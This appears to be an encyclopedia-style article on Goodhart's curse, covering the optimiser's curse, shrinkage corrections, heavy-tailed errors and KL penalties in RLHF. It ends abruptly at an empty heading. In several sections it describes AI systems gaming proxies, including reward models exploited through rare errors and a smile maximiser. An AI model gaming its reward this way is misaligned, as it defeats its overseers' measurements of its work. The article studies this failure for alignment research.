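# Goodhart's curse: what goes wrong when an AI maximises its predictions of human values

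## Background: learned values, proxies and maximisation

Goodhart's curse is a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) theory that arises when a machine learns what people value, scores possible courses of action by what it has learned, and takes the one with the highest score. Learned scores contain errors, and a search for the highest score tends to end at an option whose score is too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), named the effect. He combined two older ideas, Goodhart's law from monetary economics and the optimiser's curse from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse is that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

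### The smile maximiser

Suppose engineers want an AI to make people happy. They train it on recorded smiles, because a camera cannot record happiness and, in ordinary life, people who smile are on average happier than people who do not. The smile is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the engineers care about. After training, the AI gives a high score to a room of laughing friends and a low score to a funeral, and its scores roughly match the engineers' own opinion wherever they check.

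V stands for true values, a function that gives every outcome a number based on what people actually care about. Philosophers dispute whether such a function exists. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, lists some reasons for doubt: people may not know the extent of their own values, and those values may be incomplete or contradict one another. U stands for predicted value, an AI's current best estimate of how good people would consider an outcome. In the smile case, U is little more than a count of smiles.

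Value learning is any method by which an AI infers what people value from their choices, ratings, words or brains. Training an AI on smiles is a crude example. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes a harder case, in which the AI has to learn the goals of people who are inconsistent and less intelligent than it is.

How an AI uses U is separate from how it acquired U. A utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score under its utility function. Demski and Garrabrant give the simplest model of this, the mathematical operation arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. The operation doesn't stop at an action that is good enough or check whether the highest reward is believable. Optimisation power is how strongly a search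 selects for high scores, measured for instance by the number of options it compares.

If the smile-trained AI compares a few dozen ordinary options, such as jokes, parties and days off work, the winner will probably please people. If it can search every arrangement of matter that physics allows, the winner in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the page on which Yudkowsky set out the idea, is a mass of microscopic smiling faces built out of molecules. For this option, U is enormous and V is about zero. The AI maximises the same U in both cases, but it searches a much wider range of options in the second.

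Yudkowsky points out that the best outcome by V is also above average by U, because a world arranged for real human happiness would contain more smiles than the present one. It would still contain only a tiny fraction of the smiles that are physically possible, which he puts at something like one part in 10^30. The best outcome by U, however, is close to worthless by V. The engineers' checks did not reveal this because they could test only small steps from the present world towards a happier one, and those steps raise both U and V.

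### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces it to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

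The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects to the substitution. Goodhart was making a technical point about statistical relationships, and given his job, he is unlikely to have opposed targets in general. The older wording is also more useful for AI. The link between smiles and happiness is an observed regularity that held while nobody was trying to produce smiles for their own sake. An AI that maximises smiles puts that regularity under the kind of pressure Goodhart described.

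Goodhart was probably not the first to see the problem. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noting it earlier and independently. Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more other people will corrupt it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with banks. Suppose a regulator requires every bank to hold capital reserves of 3 per cent, under some exact definition of "capital reserves". Before the rule, a bank's reserves were a fair guide to its stability. After it, accountants rework the balance sheets to show the highest reserves legally possible, and the reported figure becomes a much poorer guide. Worley adds a case from colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

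### The name and the definition

The page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, is undated, but Worley's bibliography dates it to 2017. The name was in use by September of that year, when the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, listed a post by his colleague Scott Garrabrant titled *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. That post credits the term to Yudkowsky.

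His definition is short. If U is a proxy for V, then neutrally optimising U "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". An upward divergence is an outcome for which U is higher than V, so that the AI overrates it. The arithmetic behind the definition is a single line:

U = V + (U − V)

An outcome can score highly because it is good (a large first term) or because the AI has overrated it (a large second term). A search that uses only U cannot distinguish these cases, so it selects for both. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be concentrated where value learning worked worst, because the errors there are largest.

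Yudkowsky compares the AI to a genie granting a wish. The genie looks for very large values of U, and overestimates are unusually common among those values. It searches "neutrally", without the aim of an evil genie, which would know what the wisher really meant and look for a way to spoil it while keeping to the letter of the wish.

He also expects the curse to get worse as AI becomes more powerful, because a stronger search covers more options and so finds smaller flaws. A more capable AI may predict values better for the average outcome but still, by searching further, choose an outcome where its prediction is badly off.

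The definition does not specify when the effect is severe, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017), a comment on the Arbital page, offered a partial answer from machine learning. Researchers can often make a neural network give an image a confident and absurd label by altering the image slightly, in ways chosen to exploit the network. They call such images adversarial examples. Mind suggested that a network that scores outcomes can be exploited in the same way whenever the AI can adjust very many details of the outcome at once. If so, the conditions for the curse are common, because the world has a great many details to adjust.

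### What the curse is not

When an AI scores outcomes that someone else gives it, each score may be too high or too low, but over many outcomes these errors can cancel. Goodhart's curse arises when the AI itself chooses outcomes for their high scores, because the errors in those scores are then a biased sample of all its errors.

Goodhart's curse can also occur without anyone cheating. The bank accountants and the rat catchers understood the measure and worked against its purpose, and a regulator can respond to such people with audits, penalties or a secret formula. None of these helps when a search has no hidden purpose and goes wrong because of errors in U.

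Giving an AI an openly wrong goal is another, separate failure. If engineers built a machine to fill the world with paperclips, U would have nothing to do with V, and a modest test would expose the fault. Goodhart's curse concerns a U that follows V well across the cases people can check but diverges from it under stronger search. The smile maximiser is nearly a case of an openly wrong goal, since nobody believes that happiness consists of smiling. It serves as an illustration because its error is easy to see.

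### Four mechanisms

Garrabrant argued at the end of 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced a fuller treatment, which he wrote with David Manheim. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, picture a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who therefore admits only those states of the world in which the metric exceeds some threshold. To raise the threshold is to apply more optimisation power. They speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and metric to collapse. The four kinds are these:

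- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in a city is rarely its best player.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In a toy case of Garrabrant's, U can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000; the two agree in 1,000 cases out of 1,001, and a maximiser picks the remaining one.
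- Causal: the proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy does nothing to raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent, with a different goal, exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on the proxy. A programmer whose pay depends on lines of code writes a script that churns out useless lines.

The four kinds of Goodhart error differ in how dangerous they are. Regressional error is the mildest, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable because any inexact metric produces it. It makes the top-scoring option worth less than it seems, though that option may well still be the best available. Extremal error can make the top-scoring option the worst one, and a weak search may not reveal this beforehand. In Demski and Garrabrant's rough ordering, regressional effects appear first as optimisation power rises, followed by causal, extremal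 and adversarial effects. A system that passes every test at one level of power may therefore still fail at a higher level, through an effect that had not appeared during testing.

Writers disagree about which of the four kinds make up Goodhart's curse. Worley equates it with the regressional kind, but that is too narrow to cover Yudkowsky's own example. If noise were the only problem, the winning outcome would be a fairly happy world with an inflated score, not a mass of molecular faces. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* includes the regressional, extremal and adversarial kinds but leaves out the causal kind. The adversarial kind fits poorly in a definition about neutral optimisation, but Demski and Garrabrant explain how it can arise without an outside adversary. A large enough space of options will include some that themselves carry out an adversary's strategy, and a strong search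 can find one. The core of the curse is therefore regressional and extremal, with the adversarial kind as a further danger for very powerful searches. One could also argue for including the causal kind, since happiness causes smiles and an AI that manufactures smiles directly bypasses happiness.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart wrote about relationships that collapse when they are used for control, whereas the optimiser's curse is about selection for noise. Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's curse" refers to both sources, which is one reason to prefer it to "Goodhart's law" for the problem in AI.

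### When the measure is a prediction

In each example so far, a person chose a crude proxy. The natural response is to choose a better one, and value learning is the most ambitious attempt to do so. Instead of relying on a count of smiles or tails, the AI would form its own estimate of everything people care about and revise it as evidence comes in.

Recent work suggests that Goodhart's law may still apply to an AI that learns human values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) identifies two gaps in any trained system: the objective engineers write down for training is at best a proxy for what they want, and the trained system does not fully satisfy even that objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Sven Neth that a proxy may respond to every feature people care about and still be simpler than their real values. A learned U could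 easily include everything people care about but give many things slightly the wrong weight.

It is far less obvious that slight errors of that kind are enough to cause disaster than it was with the smiles. The philosophical paper *against proxy* accepts that something goes wrong when people or machines maximise a simplified measure, but finds it not entirely clear what the problem is. A prediction of human values is the hardest case to judge, because the AI regards it as the best account of V that the evidence supports, not as a stand-in for something else.

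## How choosing the highest estimate selects for error

Selection for noise, the mildest part of Goodhart's curse, follows from very few assumptions. Economists already knew a version of it from auctions, where many bidders each estimate the value of the same item. An AI choosing between options estimates the value of each one itself, but the arithmetic is nearly the same.

### The winner's curse

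In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little from its drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill a tract of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts. Suppose the experts' estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modelled such auctions mathematically, supported the engineers' hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally.

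Choosing the highest estimate can select an overestimate even when the estimates are too low on average. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

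Evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another used different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the companies made money, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less.

Thaler says a winning bidder can be "cursed" in two senses. It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than its experts predicted. A careful bidder can avoid both by estimating what the tract is probably worth *given that* its bid is the highest. The correction should grow with the number of rivals, and the engineers warned that a bidder who beats 50 others should be worried.

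### The proof

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied the argument about auctions to decisions. A single analyst estimates the value of every option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as the figure the analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is the figure the analyst can reach with, say, a $50,000 study.

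In the notation used so far, V(i) is the true value of option i and U(i) is its estimate. The error is U(i) − V(i). Assume that every estimate is unbiased, so that if the analyst could repeat the study many times, the errors for any given option would average zero. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. The analyst knows which option is k but not which is m. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only one line:

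U(k) − V(k) ≥ U(k) − V(m) ≥ U(m) − V(m)

The left-hand term is the error in the chosen option, k. Replacing V(k) with V(m) cannot increase it, because m is truly the best option and V(m) is therefore at least as large as V(k). Replacing U(k) with U(m) cannot increase it either, because k has the highest estimate. These two replacements give the error in the truly best option, so the error in the chosen option is always at least as large.

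Now take averages over many repetitions of the study. The true values stay fixed, so m is the same option every time, and its error averages zero. The identity of k changes with the errors. This gives the result:

average of U(k) − V(k) ≥ 0

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to choose the best option. Otherwise, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average.

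The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, be equally large or be independent of each other. It also doesn't show how large the average error is or whether the analyst has chosen badly.

### How large the effect is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical error size, of 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. Its average is 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Smith and Winkler call this difference the expected disappointment.

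The highest error grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler's figures stop at ten options, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains how to compute the average maximum for far more.

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1 million | 4.86 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 |

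The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If the standard deviation is 50, an analyst who compares ten equally good options should expect a disappointment of about 77. The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, n, and never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from ten options to a million only about triples it. This slow growth depends on the errors following a bell curve, and errors with heavier tails behave differently.

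Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, since even a perfect study could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. A fault in their simulation made the published figures for this case wrong, and *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. When Δ is 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.21 when Δ is 2 and 0.07 when Δ is 3. The curse still weakens as the best option's lead grows, but much more slowly than the original figures suggested.

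The curse depends on how much the errors differ between options, so errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, and every estimate uses the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, all the estimates rise together and the ranking hardly changes. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to have a high estimate as a low one. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

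### Disappointment and loss

The inequality establishes only disappointment, meaning that the result falls below the estimate. Loss would mean that the analyst could have made a better choice with the same information. An analyst who expects 0.85 and gets 0 is disappointed but has lost nothing by the choice, because the other two options were also worth 0.

A serious objection to treating the optimiser's curse as a danger is that, if all the errors are equally large, the highest estimate is still the best guide to the best option. In the corrected example with Δ equal to 1, the analyst picks the best of three options 73 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for a random pick.

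The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), found much the same in a simulated ranking of 30 charity programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. The top-ranked programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but that programme was the best one slightly more than half the time. A donor who wanted to save the most lives should still have chosen it.

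The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly writes in *The optimizer's curse*, a July blog post, that the curse is that a naive estimate of the value of the optimiser's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad (Gelman, 2026). He had reached a parallel result in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler. In that paper's decision tree, chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks one of two actions. Someone who picks the better-looking action in every situation, and then averages the estimated payoffs of those actions, will overestimate the value of the whole tree. Gelman treats this and the choice among many options as two cases of one principle.

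The objection holds only if the errors are about equally large. In Yudkowsky's example of unequal errors, five options are each worth 10, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors.

The highest estimate among the five good options is usually near 12. To beat that, a bad option needs an error above about 32, which is only a third of a standard deviation and happens about 37 per cent of the time. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10 per cent. A maximiser that doesn't correct its estimates for error therefore picks a bad option about 90 per cent of the time. The average true value of its choice is about −17, compared with −5 for a random pick.

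The winning estimate averages about 99, but the chosen option's true value averages −17, so the disappointment is about 116. There is also a loss of 27, because any of the good options would have given 10. Choosing at random would have given a better result on average.

Unequal errors alone don't make choosing the highest estimate worse than choosing at random. In another of titotal's simulations, half of the 30 programmes were speculative, with errors four times as large as the others, but their true effects came from the same distribution. Choosing the highest estimate meant picking a speculative programme 93 per cent of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes and chose the best-looking of the rest would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average. But choosing the highest estimate still beat choosing at random, which would have saved no lives on average. The search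 is harmful in Yudkowsky's example because the options with the largest errors are also the worst ones. The statistics cannot show whether an AI's predictions of human values have that pattern.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate, before choosing, with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what options of this kind are usually worth. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented this solution to readers interested in the risks of AI. One of his examples was a charity evaluator who is sceptical of the claim that work on those risks has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser answered that some scepticism is justified, and that Bayes' rule determines how much.

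For normally distributed values and errors, the calculation is short. Let M be the mean of the prior, τ its standard deviation and s the standard deviation of the error in a particular estimate U. Then:

adjusted estimate = b × U + (1 − b) × M, where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The factor b lies between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as the error grows relative to the real differences between options. The adjustment barely changes an estimate when b is close to 1, and moves it close to the prior mean when b is close to 0. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In titotal's simulations, b was 0.8 for the well-tested programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. Since the prior mean was zero, a speculative programme needed an estimate four times as high as a well-tested programme's to rank equally.

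The formula also explains why the objection about equal errors was right. When every option has the same prior and error variance, b is the same for all of them, so shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing their order. The correction changes the choice only when the options differ in prior or error variance.

In Yudkowsky's example, the shrinkage factor b differs greatly between the good and bad options. Suppose the analyst knows that options like these are worth −5 on average with a standard deviation of 15, as these ten are. Then b is 225/229, or about 0.98, for the good options and 225/10,225, or about 0.02, for the bad ones. A typical winning estimate among the bad options shrinks from 96 to about −3, while the best estimate among the good options shrinks only from about 12.3 to about 12.0. To win after this correction, a bad option would need an original estimate of about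 770, which is almost eight standard deviations of error above its true value. The corrected maximiser picks a good option practically every time and gets a value of 10 instead of −17.

This works because the adjusted estimate is unbiased in a different sense. The original estimates are unbiased for a fixed true value, so if an option is worth 10, repeated studies will average 10. But the analyst has only one set of estimates, which many different true values could have produced. The adjusted estimate is the average true value given everything the analyst has observed. Choosing the highest adjusted estimate uses no information beyond those observations, so the choice cannot introduce a new bias. The careful bidder at the oil auction reasons in much the same way.

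*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* goes further than Smith and Winkler by proving that the correction removes loss as well as disappointment. An analyst who maximises the adjusted estimates does at least as well on average as one who maximises the raw estimates, and does better unless the two always make the same choice.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of options that the prior describes, not for each one. In Yudkowsky's example, the corrected maximiser still expects about 12 and gets 10, but such errors would cancel over many sets of options drawn from the prior.

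A simpler remedy prevents disappointment on average but doesn't improve the choice. The analyst obtains two independent estimates of every option, chooses the option with the highest first estimate, and uses its second estimate to predict the result. The errors in the second estimate didn't influence the choice, so they still average zero. Machine learning researchers do this when they select a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. In Yudkowsky's example, the second estimate of the chosen option would average −17, so the analyst would correctly expect a bad result.

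### What the correction needs

The proof assumes that the analyst's prior matches the actual distribution of true values, and that the analyst knows how large the errors are. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails. The example of the ten options shows how badly it fails.

Suppose the analyst believes that all ten errors have a standard deviation of 2. The factor b is then 0.98 for every option, so the ranking doesn't change and the maximiser still picks a bad option 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the analyst has the error sizes right but believes that such options are worth 50 on average, still with a standard deviation of 15. Shrinkage pulls the estimates for the bad options up to about 50, because those estimates contain little information, while the estimates for the good options stay near 13. The maximiser then picks a bad option practically every time and averages −20,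 which is worse than with no correction.

A very wide prior may look like the modest choice, but it hardly shrinks the estimates and so barely reduces the curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that this is usually what happens, because people who know little about a subject tend to have priors that are too wide.

The Bayesian answer requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" Some organisations can reasonably estimate them from data. Meta runs large numbers of randomised tests on its products, and the tests that lead to a launch tend to overstate the benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a prior estimated from data, and reports less bias than existing methods. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts given to AI models, applies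 the same kind of shrinkage to the best prompt's score in each round of testing. The noise in those scores was larger than the real differences between prompts, so the correction was substantial.

Even with plenty of data, a wrong prior can distort the estimates. In an earlier version of the Meta paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the results have been selected. They therefore give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, to limit the damage from a wrong prior.

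Charity evaluators are in a harder position because, as titotal points out, they never observe a programme's true effect. They see only estimates that mix real differences with errors, so they have to guess how much of the spread is real. They also have to guess how far the errors are shared between programmes, and an evaluator who wrongly treats them as independent will correct too much. Partly for such reasons, the evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse. It does discount weak evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate depends almost entirely on one experiment.

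Several readers of Muehlhauser's essay raised a more general form of the same worry. One argued that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which rest on judgements about the prior and the errors that may also be wrong. This argument doesn't count against shrinkage where those judgements have a good basis, as they do at Meta. But a maximiser that underestimates the error in its estimates of some options will shrink those estimates too little, which makes it more likely to choose those options. Whether an AI that is uncertain about human values can avoid this depends on how it would learn the size of its own errors.

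## When selection on a flawed measure still works and when it fails

An AI that cannot fully correct its estimates may still do well by choosing the option with the highest one. Whether it does depends on the pattern of its errors. Yudkowsky left the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse open, and researchers have since worked some of them out for a simple model, in which predicted value is true value plus an error X:

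U = V + X

The options come from some distribution, such as all the plans an AI might generate. Selection means discarding every option whose U is below a threshold t. The theorems describe how the average V of the remaining options changes as t rises. Most of them assume that V and X are independent, so that an option's true value gives no information about its error.

### Normal errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, start from the case in which V and X both follow bell curves centred on 0. The average V of the options with a given U then lies on a straight line:

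average V given U = b × U

Here b is the shrinkage factor from the Bayesian correction. If value and error have equal variance, b is one half, so an option with a U of 6 is worth 3 on average. Each further unit of U adds half a unit of expected V, however high U already is. Thomas and Kwa conclude that selecting on such a proxy is inefficient but still increases value.

Suppose an AI picks the option with the highest U from a million, with V and X both having a standard deviation of 1. Its choice has a U of about 6.9 on average and a V of about 3.4. An AI that could observe V directly would find an option worth about 4.9. The first AI's choice is worth only about half its U, but that is still far better than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average. More search also helps, since the AI's choice would be worth only about 1.8 if it had a hundred options.

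Selection on U helps because bell curves fall off so quickly. Of the results at least four standard deviations above the mean, only about one in a hundred is at least five above it. A very large error is therefore much rarer than a fairly large error combined with a fairly large value. When U is 6, an error of 3 with a value of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as an error of 6 with a value of 0.

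### Light and heavy tails

Not everything falls off like a bell curve. Financial returns, for example, produce extreme gains and losses far more often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. Let P(X > x) be the chance that the error exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number c, however small,

e^(cx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

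An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. It is light-tailed if that chance falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. Bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed.

With heavy tails, a high total usually comes almost entirely from one source. Thomas and Kwa illustrate this with value V and error X whose probability densities are both proportional to e^(−√|x|). For the total U to reach 100, it is about 63 times as likely that one of the two contributes everything as that each contributes 50. A high score is then almost all value or almost all error, with equal odds. If one tail is slightly heavier, the odds become unequal. Suppose V has half the scale of X, so that its 99th percentile is half as large. A total of 100 is then about 63 times as likely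 to come from error as from value, and a total of 1,000 is almost 500,000 times as likely to.

A smaller example shows how the distribution of the error changes the result. Half of all options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). An option passes a threshold t if V plus its error exceeds t, so a good option needs an error above t − 1 and a bad one needs an error above t + 1. The table gives the average V of the passing options for errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−x), and a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1.

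| Threshold for U | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, the extra 2 points that a bad option needs become very unlikely as the threshold rises, so almost all the options that pass are good. With exponential errors, a bad option is e² (about 7.4) times less likely to pass than a good one at any threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't improve the mix of options that pass. With power-law errors, an error above 102 is almost as likely as one above 100. At a threshold of 101, good and bad options therefore pass about equally often, and the AI does little better than choosing at random.

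### What Thomas and Kwa proved

The last column of the table is an instance of a general theorem. Thomas and Kwa assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. This means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high threshold, because a huge sum nearly always contains one huge error. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by somewhat more than a factor of t. Then, as t increases, the average V of the options with U above t returns to the average V of all options. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

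Their technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), proves it by dividing the possible values of V into four ranges. The boundaries depend on a margin h, which grows with t but much more slowly.

- V is below −h. Few options are this bad, and they need an error even larger than t to pass.
- V is between −h and h. Nearly all options are here. The tail of X is so flat that an error above t − V is about equally likely for every V in this range, so passing the threshold gives almost no information about V.
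- V is between h and t − h. Such an option needs a large value and a large error together, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
- V is above t − h. The value reaches the threshold almost unaided, but this is rare compared with an enormous error, because V has the lighter tail.

Almost all the options that pass therefore come from the second range, and they are an ordinary sample of it. In Thomas and Kwa's main example, the average V increases under mild selection, then falls back as the threshold rises further.

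The appendix also proves a converse. If the tail of the error is lighter than every exponential curve, as with a bell curve or an error that has a maximum size, and V has no upper limit, then the average V of the selected options grows without limit as t rises. For example, an option worth less than 50 needs an error above t − 50 to pass, whereas one worth more than 51 can pass with an error of t − 51. When t is high enough, the smaller error is so much more likely that nearly every option that passes is worth more than 50. The same reasoning applies to any other value of V.

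An AI can search arbitrarily hard for high scores on a flawed U without losing value if U's errors are independent of V and have light enough tails. If the errors have much heavier tails than V, some search increases V, but searching harder loses that gain. If V has a much heavier tail than the errors, the errors hardly matter, because high scores come almost entirely from high V.

Thomas and Kwa apply this to a proposal for using AI in alignment research, in which people rate plans written by an AI and keep those with very high ratings. V is the true quality of a plan and X is the rater's error. Since nobody knows how heavy the tail of V is, it is safer to make the tail of X light. One reader suggested averaging many independent ratings. If single errors follow the power law in the table, the average of 100 of them has a tail about 100 times smaller, but it still falls off as 1/x², so averaging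 raises the threshold at which selection fails without preventing the failure.

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since the selected options are only as bad as options nobody selected. The objection is correct about the mathematics. If V and X are independent, selecting for high U cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. For any fixed error x, an option passes when V is above t − x, and the average of the values above a cutoff cannot be lower than the average of all values. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

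One of the authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a network that loses an old skill while learning a new one. He added that a random outcome might be a disaster if a very capable AI produced it. That depends on what the options are like before any selection, which the theorem does not specify. The theorem implies an outcome as bad as Yudkowsky's molecular smiling faces only if randomly picked arrangements of matter are already that bad.

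### Penalties for moving away from a base model

Developers of language models do not usually pick from a fixed list of options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a base model that has learned to produce text. They train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output, and then adjust the base model to score highly on it. The reward model's score is U. To keep its errors in check, developers subtract a penalty when the new model's outputs differ too much from the base model's. The new model maximises

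average U − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the new model produces output x with probability P(x) and the base model produces it with probability Q(x), then KL is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs.

The KL penalty assumes that the reward model is accurate for outputs like those the base model already produces. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, another distribution can have an average as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

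Suppose the base model's rewards follow a power law, with a chance of 1/r³ that a reward exceeds r. A reward above one million then has a chance of one in 10^18. If training raises that chance to one in 10,000 and leaves everything else nearly unchanged, the average reward rises by about 150, because these rare outputs have an average reward of 1.5 million. The KL is about 0.003 nats (units of KL based on the natural logarithm). If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 150 would require a KL of at least 11,250 nats.

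The altered model behaves like the base model 9,999 times in 10,000. Its average U is enormous, but its average V barely changes if V is light-tailed, because a small KL allows only a small change in the average of a light-tailed quantity. Another theorem extends the result to language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. These theorems hold even if V and X are not independent.

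The result is better when V and X are independent and both light-tailed. As developers weaken the penalty, the average V of the best model under it grows without limit if V has no maximum. The best model multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so training favours high V as well as high X.

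Kwa and colleagues note that the failure theorem proves that models with huge reward, tiny KL and no added value exist, but does not prove that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case V might grow too. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold KL at a fixed level. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. To get more reward at the same KL, it can exploit larger errors and offset the extra KL by exploiting errors less often or letting quality fall. Quality matters less to its total reward once most of that reward comes from the errors.

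A reward with a maximum prevents this kind of failure but can introduce a new error. A stock-trading AI whose developers cap its reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another option is to penalise chi-squared divergence from the base model. A comment under the 2023 post cites a theorem, published by Cassidy Laidlaw in 2025, that limits the gap between U and V if the two are sufficiently correlated and this divergence is small. Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of probabilities, so it rises sharply when a very rare output becomes less rare. In the power-law example above, it is about 10^10. The drawback, the commenter notes, is that the new model cannot become vastly more likely than the base model to take any particular action, so the method is useful mainly when the base model is already capable.

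### The tails of two reward models

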